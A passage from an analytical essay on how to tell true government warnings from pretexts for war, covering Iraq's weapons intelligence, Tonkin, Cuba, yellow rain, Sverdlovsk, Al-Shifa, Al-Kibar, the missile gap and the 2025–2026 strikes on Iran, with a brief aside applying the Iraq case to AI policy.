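By then the United States was also already moving towards war. Congress had authorised force in October 2002, before the inspectors arrived. Herring and Robinson cite British documents from July 2002 in which officials reported that Washington regarded war as inevitable. The invasion went ahead less than two weeks after ElBaradei rebutted the nuclear evidence. This suggests that the decision to invade no longer depended on the nuclear claim, although officials may still have sincerely feared the other weapons.

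### What each inquiry examined

The official inquiries seem to contradict one another less once their terms of reference are set side by side.

| Inquiry | What it examined | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate committee, 2004 | How the agencies reached their judgements | Most of the main judgements were overstated or unsupported. It found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change them. |
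| Butler, 2004 | British intelligence on Iraq's weapons | The dossier went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence and lost important warnings. |
| Silberman and Robb, 2005 | The US agencies, but not how politicians used their work | The cause was poor collection and analysis. It found no evidence of political pressure. |
| US Senate committee, 2008 | Whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence | Many claims about weapons matched the agencies' estimates but left out disagreements. Claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda had no such support. |
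| Chilcot, 2016 | Britain's decision to go to war, and the war itself | Ministers presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It found no evidence that Blair's office improperly influenced the dossier's text. |

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) left the question of whether officials had misused intelligence to a second phase. The White House also refused to show the committee the president's daily intelligence briefs. The Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005) named "groupthink" among CIA analysts as one of the committee's explanations. Groupthink could explain the errors in the estimate, but not what politicians did with it. Three Democrats on the committee complained in their additional views that the main report understated the pressure on analysts.

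The Silberman-Robb commission, which saw the daily briefs, found that a series of short reports on one subject could look like growing confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

When the Senate committee finished the second phase in 2008, its Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, accused the administration of presenting intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent", according to FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. Rockefeller had a partisan interest in that conclusion, and his summary is harsher than many of the committee's findings about weapons.

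### Error, pressure or deception

The political scientist Robert Jervis defended the analysts' basic belief as reasonable, given Iraq's history. He thought better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. The record largely supports him. Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had weapons, and the commission accepted that doubts would have remained even if a spy had reached one of Saddam's closest advisers. But Iraq's history explains the analysts' belief better than their certainty, and it does not explain why the CIA refused to look up the dimensions of a rocket.

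Others put more weight on politics. Joshua Rovner, also a political scientist, argued that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have committed to a controversial policy and need help winning support for it. Paul Pillar, then the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, said the Bush administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He argued that analysts could sense what the administration wanted without anyone telling them to change a finding.

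The dates suggest that pressure did not cause the two most important errors. The agencies raised their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, under President Clinton, after Curveball began to talk. The CIA formed its view of the tubes in 2001, before there was a campaign for war. Pressure better explains why the language became so firm in 2002. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) judged that the shift between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The best single piece of evidence for such influence is the Energy Department's position, which a former senior intelligence officer said had "made sense politically but not substantively".

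The commission relied heavily on the fact that analysts all denied changing a judgement under pressure. Their denials are some evidence, but an analyst who had given in to pressure would have had good reason to deny it, and might not have noticed.

Herring and Robinson make the stronger charge that British officials misled people by leaving things out and by framing them deceptively. They distinguish this from lying, which they define as stating something one knows or suspects to be false. In March 2002 the government was planning a paper on four countries with dangerous weapons. John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC, suggested covering only Iraq, and said one advantage was that readers would be less likely to notice that Iraq's weapons were "not that exceptional". The government narrowed the paper to Iraq. Two days after Scarlett's suggestion, Blair wrote privately that the immediate weapons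 problems did not seem obviously worse than three years earlier. Major General Michael Laurie, who helped to gather intelligence for the dossier, later told the Chilcot inquiry that its purpose was "to make a case for war".

Some of their evidence is weaker. One Foreign Office official proposed describing Iraq's chemicals in terms of the bombs and warheads they could fill, so that the public wouldn't notice that the estimated quantity had fallen, but the drafters didn't adopt the proposal. Other emails suggest restraint. Blair's communications chief, Alastair Campbell, wrote that nothing should appear unless Scarlett and the agencies were completely happy with it, and another official said that Blair's office wanted the strongest document possible "within the bounds of the available intelligence".

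The most telling evidence is the JIC's secret assessment of 28 October. A month after the dossier came out, the JIC still wrote only that intelligence "indicates" production of chemical and biological weapons. Ministers had told the public that Iraq's production of these weapons was an intelligence judgement, and Blair had called it beyond doubt. If Report X had really changed the experts' assessment, the stronger wording should have appeared in the secret assessment too.

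Officials could sincerely believe that Iraq had the weapons and still deceive the public about the evidence. Butler said in 2007 that Blair had sincerely believed in the weapons but had been "disingenuous" about how well the intelligence proved they existed. Herring and Robinson leave open whether Blair lied in his foreword or had first deceived himself, and the documents don't settle the question. They do show that British officials knew their case was thin while they were making it sound strong. The American documents about the tubes show that the CIA made an honest mistake and became more committed to it through overconfidence. They also show that later public statements made the agencies sound more united than they were.

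### Lessons for AI policy

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, applied the case to artificial intelligence in *Lessons from the Iraq War about AI policy* (2025). He argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the war possible even though Iraq had nothing to do with them. Before the attacks, advocates of overthrowing Saddam were one of several factions in the administration. The attacks seemed to vindicate their general outlook, and these advocates had a policy ready. The public was not calling for an invasion until the administration began to argue for one.

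Shlegeris thinks an AI disaster far short of human extinction could do something similar. For example, if criminals used a model to kill many people, the officials who responded might be mainly afraid of AI systems seizing power, even though the disaster provided no evidence about that risk. They might then choose a bad policy or carry out a good one badly. Shlegeris said he was no expert on the war.

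Readers challenged both Shlegeris's history and his analogy. Some thought he had left out oil. Another pointed out that the United States has started many wars, so an explanation built on one unusual shock may explain too little. Shlegeris replied that Iraq was unusual because it was a war to prevent a future problem, and the critic offered Grenada and Panama as counterexamples. Someone also noted that 15 of the 19 hijackers were Saudi, yet nobody had a plan ready for invading Saudi Arabia, and the American economy depended on Saudi oil. A shock may help factions that have a plan, but they still face practical limits on what they can do.

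The objection most relevant to AI is that an enemy carried out the attacks, which made opposition to the war look like sympathy for terrorists. An AI accident might be more like a bridge collapse, after which people argue about blame without rallying behind a leader. That seems right for a malfunction, but less so if the model belonged to a rival country or terrorists had used it.

Even where the analogy holds, a ready-made plan is weak evidence of a pretext. People who foresaw a danger will also have prepared for it and will say the disaster proved them right. A better test is whether the plan would have prevented the disaster its supporters cite. Overthrowing Saddam would not have stopped the attacks of 11 September.

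## What do other disputed cases show, including those where the warning was right?

A sign of pretext is useful only if it is rarer in true warnings than in false ones, so we have to study warnings that were right as well. Failed warnings attract the inquiries, and most of what people know about pretexts therefore comes from cases like Iraq, where the evidence was secret. Someone who studies only those cases may conclude that secrecy is a sign of a false claim, even if it is almost as common in true warnings. Suppose half of all warnings are false, and that nine in ten false warnings and eight in ten true ones rest on secret evidence. Learning that the evidence was secret would then raise the probability that a warning is false from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent.

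Six of the seven main cases below form three pairs, and the seventh is the missile gap of the late 1950s. The warnings in all seven came from the United States, so the cases are easier to compare but are little evidence of how other governments behave.

### The Gulf of Tonkin and the Cuban missiles

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the *Maddox*, an American destroyer collecting intelligence in the Gulf of Tonkin. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) treats that attack as beyond doubt. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese naval bases on 5 August. Congress then voted, with only two senators opposed, to give President Johnson the authority he later used to expand the war.

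The second attack never happened. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), reviewed the agency's intercepted messages and found that North Vietnam's navy had spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. Marines at a listening post had misread a message about those boats as preparation for an attack, so the destroyers' crews expected one. A US Navy pilot overhead saw no boats, and within hours the patrol's commander radioed that he doubted much of what his ships had reported.

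About two hours after those doubts reached Washington, a translation of what looked like North Vietnam's own account of the battle arrived and became the administration's main proof. According to Hanyok, the NSA had run two separate messages together, and its analysts were not sure which battle the messages described. In what he calls an analytic "coin toss", they decided it was the supposed attack because the time of the intercept matched.

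Nobody outside the intelligence agencies could check this. The NSA's official chronology used only the six of 59 relevant intelligence reports that could suggest North Vietnamese aggression. It left out a North Vietnamese summary of the week's fighting, intercepted on 6 August, which covered 2 and 5 August but mentioned nothing on the 4th. Congressional investigators later got their material from that chronology.

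Hanyok concluded that NSA staff believed in the attack and "deliberately skewed" their reports to support it. He found no conspiracy to invent evidence and rejected the idea that staff had given in to administration pressure. Louis Giles, the NSA's policy director, set out to refute some of Hanyok's statements in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), but he called the argument that no attack took place more convincing than earlier versions. The agency was slow to release Hanyok's study. According to the National Security Archive, the New York Times reported that senior officials feared comparisons with Iraq.

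Administration officials had also drafted a similar resolution in June and shelved it because Johnson wanted to look moderate before the November election. That suggests he used the incident to get something he already wanted, but it doesn't show that he knew the report was false.

In a second false alarm, on 18 September, two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared air strikes but first ordered a search. It found no debris and no oil slick, so the report looked much weaker after a day of checking. Johnson did not retaliate. He may have learned caution, or he may have had less need of an incident now that he had his resolution.

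In October 1962 the Kennedy administration had taken more time. A U-2 spy plane photographed Cuba on the 14th, and eight days later President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building bases there for missiles that could reach American cities. He imposed a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine".

Kent (1972), one of the CIA officers who showed the photographs to allied leaders, wrote in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* that untrained viewers had to trust the photo interpreters, though people often remember the pictures as proof that anyone could see. Such viewers could make out some long cylinders and things that looked like oil trucks, but couldn't tell that these were missile sites or that the countryside was Cuban. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, admitted that he "had to take their word for it", according to The Digital Journalist's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962*.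 Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at the pictures for a few seconds, and President de Gaulle of France said he didn't need to see them.

An ordinary newspaper reader could therefore hardly check the claim any better in 1962 than in 1964. But Kennedy's officers also showed the photographs to people who had reason to object. Hugh Gaitskell, leader of the British opposition, had suspected Kennedy of passing off anti-aircraft missiles as offensive weapons, but admitted after the briefing that he had been wrong. A sceptical writer at Le Monde was persuaded partly because Fidel Castro had complained about American aircraft over Cuba, which confirmed that the United States could have taken the pictures.

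The photographs also contradicted the agencies' own September estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba, so the interpreters were not simply finding what their superiors expected. A blockade, unlike an air strike, left time to look again. According to CIA documents in the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* (2022), all 24 medium-range launchers were at full readiness by late October. The Soviet Union then agreed to take its missiles home. Castro refused to admit inspectors, so American ships and aircraft verified the withdrawal from outside.

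Kennedy was right about the Soviet missiles in Cuba but not candid about how the crisis ended. He secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) describes the "public dissembling" and private disinformation that hid the deal. Proof that a government lied about one part of a crisis is therefore weak evidence that it invented the danger.

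### Yellow rain and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia. According to *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001), the evidence came mainly from refugees and laboratories. Hmong refugees from Laos said that aircraft had sprayed them with a yellow liquid that made people vomit blood. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota found trichothecenes, a family of toxins made by moulds, on leaves and stems said to come from a Cambodian battlefield.

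The case weakened as more people examined it. A US Army laboratory tested more than 80 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British government scientists found none in about 70 samples, even in portions of material that had tested positive in Minnesota. Defenders of the accusation reasonably replied that the toxins can disappear from a leaf in less than a week and that most of these samples had been in storage for months. But Canadian scientists found trichothecenes in the blood of five Thais who had never reported an attack, which suggested that the toxins might come from food.

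British scientists had meanwhile discovered that the yellow spots consisted mainly of pollen. American officials answered that the Soviets must have added it to carry the poison into victims' lungs, and one government toxicologist called the result "a very clever, clever mixture". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and his colleagues proposed that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen grains were hollow, as if bees had digested them, and neighbouring spots on one leaf contained pollen from different plants. Meselson's group watched bee swarms in Thailand in 1984, flying almost too high to see, shower an acre or more with yellow droppings.

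The interviews also proved unreliable. American officials had made it clear what they were looking for, asked leading questions and allowed Hmong military leaders to choose the witnesses. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin went through 217 interview records and found only five people who described all the symptoms in Haig's report. Nobody ever recovered a contaminated shell or bomb fragment.

Laos and Vietnam refused to let a United Nations team visit the sites of the alleged attacks, and the team reached no firm conclusion. Critics accused the Reagan administration of using the charge to embarrass Moscow and to justify new American chemical weapons. By 2001 Washington still had not withdrawn the charge, although Robert Gates had admitted during his confirmation hearing as CIA director that a matching claim about Afghanistan was false. Tucker thought that some other chemical might have been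 used in Laos and Cambodia, so the evidence that fungal toxins were not used is stronger than the evidence that no chemical weapons were used at all.

The American accusation over Sverdlovsk was also directed at the Soviet Union, and for years it had the same leading sceptic. Anthrax killed at least 66 people in that city in the spring of 1979. American intelligence concluded that spores had escaped from a military laboratory, and the US government accused the Soviet government of breaking the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and kept foreign investigators out.

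The CIA asked Meselson to examine the evidence, and he doubted the agency's explanation. After Soviet doctors presented their autopsy data in 1988, he called the meat story "completely plausible". *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) suggests that the failure of the yellow rain charge had probably made him more suspicious of the agencies now blaming the laboratory.

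In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, said the military had caused the outbreak. He then let Meselson's team in. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from a list of families owed compensation, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives. They could locate 66 patients, and 60 of them had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long that began at the military laboratory. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line.

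The team used weather records to work out the date. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended classes at an army base inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Between then and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the line of cases only on that Monday. The team concluded that the laboratory was the source, which meant that Meselson had been wrong.

Even so, the American account contained errors. Early reports put the dead at about a thousand. Because people kept dying for nearly two months, analysts also assumed that some victims must have eaten infected meat, but inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness. As with the claim about pollen, officials added a detail to protect their theory from an awkward fact. At Sverdlovsk the theory was right even though the detail was wrong. Experts still disagree about how much anthrax was released. Meselson estimated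 no more than a gram, which might have come from permitted defensive research, while American analysts thought it must have been pounds.

Judging by the accuser's reputation and the accused's secrecy would have led to the same conclusion about Sverdlovsk and yellow rain, and that conclusion would have been wrong in one case. A better guide was how well each claim held up as investigators learned more. At Sverdlovsk, both sides agreed that people had died of anthrax but disputed the cause, which investigators could test against graves, addresses and weather records. With yellow rain, it was never clear that the attacks had taken place, and better tests kept discrediting evidence that they had.

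### Al-Shifa and Al-Kibar

On 20 August 1998, less than two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, US cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The Clinton administration said the factory had produced the nerve agent VX for Osama bin Laden's organisation. The physical evidence was one soil sample, secretly collected near the plant, which reportedly contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX.

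Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reported that officials had released hardly any information about the sample or its analysis. Tucker writes that a careful investigator would have wanted confirmation by a laboratory in a neutral country, control samples to rule out something like pesticide residue, and a record of everyone who had handled the soil. Officials also said at first, wrongly, that the plant made no medicines. The United States opposed Sudan's request for a United Nations investigation. No public evidence has since shown that the factory made VX or its ingredients.

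Some critics thought Clinton ordered the strike to distract the public from the Monica Lewinsky affair, about which he had testified three days earlier. The embassy bombings explain the timing at least as well. Sudan's request for inspectors to visit the ruins is more informative than the timing, because an innocent government had much more reason to make that request than a guilty one, although a guilty one might have made it as a bluff.

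On 6 September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. The United States said nothing publicly about its intelligence for seven months. Officials told The Washington Times (2008) that they had not wanted to provoke Syria into retaliating, though members of Congress objected to the secrecy. On 24 April 2008, US officials said the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help and capable of producing plutonium.

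These officials were confident that the building was a reactor. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reported that it was laid out like the North Korean reactor that had made plutonium for bombs, and that it had no power lines to carry electricity away. But the officials had only "low confidence" that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because, according to 6abc, the site had no reprocessing plant, which Syria would have needed to extract the plutonium.

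The White House was less careful on the same day. Its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was "not intended for peaceful purposes". The two positions are compatible, because an analyst with thin evidence may still think weapons are the most likely explanation. But readers of the statement would have thought the judgement was firmer than it was.

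The analysts' caution seems to have affected policy. President Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had turned down an Israeli request to bomb the site because the agencies could not confirm a weapons programme. Syria demolished the ruins, let international inspectors visit once and then refused further access. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria's plans for the plutonium remain unproven, and the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme would centre on a similar gap between capability and intention.

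A more recent accusation against Sudan shows how hard it is to judge a claim on the day a government makes it. In January 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the head of Sudan's army, alleging that his forces had used chemical weapons, and again published no evidence. Sudan denied the allegation and complained that Washington had bypassed the international chemical weapons inspectorate, according to Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. The case at first resembled Al-Shifa, but the broadcaster France 24 then found signs that the army may have used chlorine in two incidents in September 2024, according to *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas*. More documents emerged in September 2026, and an assessment quoted in RUSI's *Trove of documents reveals alleged chemical weapons stockpile in Sudan* (2026) called the indicators "strongly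 consistent" with a chemical weapons programme, though not definitive. The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) reported that several countries had formally asked Sudan for clarification.

### The missile gap

The supposed "missile gap" of the late 1950s rested on intelligence estimates rather than a single incident. In August 1958, a National Intelligence Estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In June 1961, the agencies thought it had 50 to 100 launchers for them. By September, after studying more satellite photographs, they had cut that estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number of operational launchers was about four.

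The early forecast described what Soviet factories could build if they tried, but politicians repeated it as if it described what the factories were building. Several people had reasons to encourage that belief. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in the 1960 presidential election. The US Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, tended to give the highest estimates. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, because he wanted the West to believe it. His boast was weaker evidence than an adversary's confession usually is, since he gained from being thought dangerous.

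Kennedy may well have believed in the missile gap, since the official estimates were still high when he ran. President Eisenhower doubted it, partly because of U-2 photographs that he would not publish, and the Soviet Union had rejected his 1955 proposal for each side to inspect the other from the air. Kennedy kept expanding the American missile force after the estimates fell sharply, which suggests the gap had not been his only reason for wanting more missiles.

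### Which signs separated true from false

The accusers' secrecy is almost useless for telling real warnings from pretexts in these seven cases, because they kept important evidence secret in all of them. A refusal by the accused to allow inspections is not much more useful, because governments keep inspectors out to protect other secrets or assert their sovereignty as well as to hide guilt.

Haste is a better sign that a warning is false or unproven. In three of the four such cases, officials acted or went public before anyone had carried out an obvious check, such as searching the sea for wreckage or sending soil to a second laboratory. In the three cases where the warning was right, Kennedy's advisers took about a week, and the accusations over Sverdlovsk and Al-Kibar took months. Seven famous cases are too few to yield a reliable rate, and someone facing a real emergency may have no time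 to check. The accuser refused to let others inspect in only one case, Al-Shifa, but such a refusal is harder to excuse than one by the accused.

| Sign | True warnings: Cuba, Sverdlovsk, Al-Kibar (the reactor) | False or unproven: Tonkin, yellow rain, Al-Shifa, missile gap |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser kept important evidence secret | All three, at least at first | All four |
| The accuser acted or went public before obvious checks | None | Tonkin, yellow rain, Al-Shifa |
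| The accuser changed its reasons or patched its explanation | Sverdlovsk | Yellow rain, Al-Shifa |
| The accused refused inspection | All three, wholly or in part | Yellow rain, missile gap |
| The accuser opposed inspection | None | Al-Shifa |

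## Did the case for striking Iran in 2025 and 2026 match the intelligence?

By the spring of 2025 Iran had enriched uranium almost to the purity needed for a bomb, but American intelligence agencies did not think it was building one. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and nine days later American forces struck three of its nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war, and their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Both times, President Trump described a greater danger than his agencies did, and the gap was wider in 2026.

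### June 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that US intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran "is not building a nuclear weapon". Trump answered that he didn't "care what she said", as Freedom Bunker's *Ex-CIA Officer Says The Agency Delivered The Same Iran Verdict Three Times* (2026) recounts. Gabbard then said Iran could have a weapon within months.

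Her two statements are compatible, because the first was about what Iran was doing and the second was about how fast it could produce a weapon. Trump had a real argument about speed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House offers shifting rationales for war with Iran*, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought before the strikes that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first device in "probably less than one week". The agency estimated that producing a weapon would take two to four months.

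UN inspectors had also given cause for alarm. The IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The 2015 nuclear agreement had set a limit of 3.67 per cent, but Trump abandoned it in 2018. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Since 2019 Iran had repeatedly failed to cooperate fully on undeclared nuclear material and activities, according to Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and Security Council* (2026).

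The board's finding made Iran's denials less credible, but it did not show that Iran had decided to build a bomb. Israel had given Washington intelligence it considered alarming, though American agencies doubted that it showed Iran getting closer to a bomb. The case for the June strikes therefore rested on strong evidence that Iran could build a bomb but weak evidence that it intended to.

### February 2026

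Trump said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. American agencies were more cautious, but they thought Iran would now need four to eight months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one warhead. The programme could become an urgent threat again only if Iran was rebuilding it.

In a video on 28 February, Trump said that Iran had "attempted to rebuild". The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) found no evidence that Iran had resumed enrichment or tried to dig up its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of which was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. It also reported continuing work at a deeply buried site near Natanz and signs of cleanup at bombed sites, so Trump's claim had some basis. The association opposed the war, but officials at the IAEA and in the US government gave similar accounts. Rafael Grossi,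 who heads the IAEA, said his agency saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons", and answered "no" when CNN asked whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb. On the day the war began, an unnamed US official told reporters that the short-term threat came from Iran's conventional missiles.

Trump also said that Iran's missiles "could soon reach the American homeland". The DIA had judged in 2025 that Iran could have an intercontinental missile by 2035 if it decided to build one. Trump left out both the date and the condition. US intelligence agencies had overestimated this threat before. In 1999 they expected the United States to face such a missile from Iran by 2015. Iran did have many shorter-range missiles that could hit Israel, American bases and parts of Europe, and US officials said it was making 100 a month.

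Officials gave different versions of the claim that Iran was about to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that Iran had been planning to strike first. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was going to attack anyway, that Iran would then hit American forces, and that the United States struck first to reduce its casualties. Trump rejected that account and said that, in his opinion, Iran would have attacked first.

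In Rubio's version, Iran would have been retaliating for an attack by an American ally, and Washington could have tried to prevent that attack. His version does not require any Iranian plan to start a war. Over the previous two years, Iran had fired missiles only in response to attacks. US officials who had seen the classified assessments told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the assessments contained no sign of sudden progress on missiles or nuclear work. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Iran threatened Israel but posed no imminent threat to the United States.

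The choice of targets also didn't fit well with the aim of stopping Iran from getting a bomb. Two days into the campaign, Grossi said he had seen no major military activity against nuclear sites. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told Congress in a classified briefing after the June strikes that the Isfahan tunnels were too deep for even the largest American bunker-busting bomb, according to CNN reporting cited by the Arms Control Association. Planners may therefore have left the uranium alone because they couldn't reach it. If so, the bombing could not "ensure" that Iran never got a weapon, which is what Trump had promised.

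### What officials told Congress

On 17 March Joe Kent, the political appointee who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned with a public letter in which he wrote that Iran had "posed no imminent threat" and that Israel had goaded Trump into the war. Kent gave up a senior post over this, so he probably meant it. His resignation is weaker evidence that he was right, because his field was terrorism rather than uranium enrichment, and his letter mixed a judgement about Iran with a complaint about Israel.

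Gabbard's written testimony to the Senate the next day is better evidence. In it, she stated that Iran had made "no efforts" since June 2025 to rebuild its enrichment capability, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gabbard tells senators Iranian regime is degraded but still intact* (2026). When she spoke, she left that out and said Iran was "trying to recover" from severe damage. Warner accused her of omitting the parts that contradicted the president. She said she had been short of time, but later confirmed that the written version reflected the agencies' assessment. Gabbard had long criticised American interventions in the Middle East, so she may have welcomed that assessment, but she confirmed it even though it embarrassed the president she worked for.

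Gabbard also told senators that only the president could determine whether a threat was imminent, and she repeated this to the House a day later, according to ABC News' *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump* (2026). It is the president's job to decide whether a threat justifies using force, but intelligence agencies exist to answer factual questions such as whether Iran was preparing an attack and how long it would need to build a bomb.

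### The case for not waiting

CIA director John Ratcliffe told senators that Iran had posed an "immediate threat", and cited its missile build-up during negotiations. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Kent misguided and said that Iran's missiles and support for terrorism were "a grave and growing threat". Cotton's description is easier to defend than Trump's, because a threat can grow for years without being imminent. The attacks on American forces were also real. *You Bet This Is A War of Choice. Just Not America's*, published by JINSA, a think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, cites a US intelligence report that Iran's military had helped militants carry out at least 190 attacks on US forces in about a year.

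Supporters of the war also argued that delay would have made Iran harder to stop. A former intelligence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer before the war that American agencies were worried about how fast Iran was rebuilding its missile force. He said that in a year the force might be larger and more dispersed, and the government might have recovered from the protests weakening it, so "right now is the sweet spot". His argument was partly about danger and partly about opportunity, since an enemy's weakness makes an attack easier but not more necessary.

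The legal defence in the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) makes the point about danger more directly. The legal adviser Reed Rubinstein argued in it that a state cannot be required to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch. He wrote that the last effective chance to stop such an attack would come before that government has the weapon.

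How much force this argument has depends on how quickly Iran could finish a bomb and whether anyone would notice.

| | Before the June 2025 strikes | Before the February 2026 war |
|---|---|---|
| Time to enrich enough uranium for one bomb | Probably less than a week | Four to eight months |
| Main enrichment plants | Natanz and Fordow working | Both probably out of action |
| UN inspections | Almost daily | None at the bombed sites |
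| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | About 440 kg, by the IAEA's calculation | Unverified, probably mostly in tunnels at Isfahan |

By 2026 the United States had more time than before but knew less about what Iran was doing, partly because Iran had shut inspectors out of the bombed sites after the first strikes. Grossi's statement that he saw no weapons programme was therefore less reassuring than it would have been a year earlier.

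As of November 2026, the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms or rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked, and have never seen it.

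Iran may have shut inspectors out for reasons other than guilt, since it has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for air strikes. The missing uranium justifies concern, but it is not evidence that Iran was rebuilding its programme in February. Gabbard told the House in March that the agencies had "high confidence" that they knew where the uranium was, which also weakens the argument that Washington had to act because it couldn't see what Iran was doing.

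### What "imminent" means in law

In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use this test to judge a state that strikes first. The text of the UN Charter is stricter, because Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and some other countries hold that the right also covers imminent attacks.

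A capability alone fails Webster's test because it leaves both time and a choice of means. A state that could build a weapon may never decide to, and in the meantime other states can negotiate, inspect or deter. If capability were enough, any two well-armed enemies could lawfully attack each other at any time. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor at Osirak in 1981, the United States joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning the strike and said that the military capacity "to injure or even to destroy another State" was not a sufficient basis for force, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026).

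Under looser modern readings of imminence, the test is whether this is the last good chance to prevent an attack, even if the attack is not close. Rubinstein said that any judgement of imminence should consider how destructive the weapons are, how the state has behaved and whether there will be later opportunities to reduce the danger. He cited principles that the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem published in 2012. Bethlehem was writing about non-state actors such as terrorist groups, which are much harder to inspect or negotiate with than a government.

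Even the looser test requires evidence that the last chance to act was passing. In February 2026 the agencies thought Iran was months away from having the uranium for a bomb. On 27 February Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said a deal was "within our reach", and negotiators had scheduled technical talks for the following week. After the strikes, American officials said Iran had not been serious about the talks.

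In the end Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that the war continued a conflict under way since at least June 2025, so no new justification was needed. JINSA makes a similar argument, and admits that the administration might struggle to answer doubts about imminence without releasing classified information. Rubinstein also wrote that no party had declared an end to hostilities, but the reply in Just Security points out that Trump had announced the "Official END" of the 2025 war and that the State Department later listed it among eight wars he had ended. More than 100 international lawyers had already called the war a clear violation of the Charter, according to The Straits Times' *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades*.

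The government's fullest legal defence of the war drops the claim of imminence, so it does not depend on the danger Trump described when he began the war. This doesn't prove that the claim was a pretext, because lawyers choose whichever argument is easiest to defend.

### Overriding intelligence and distorting it

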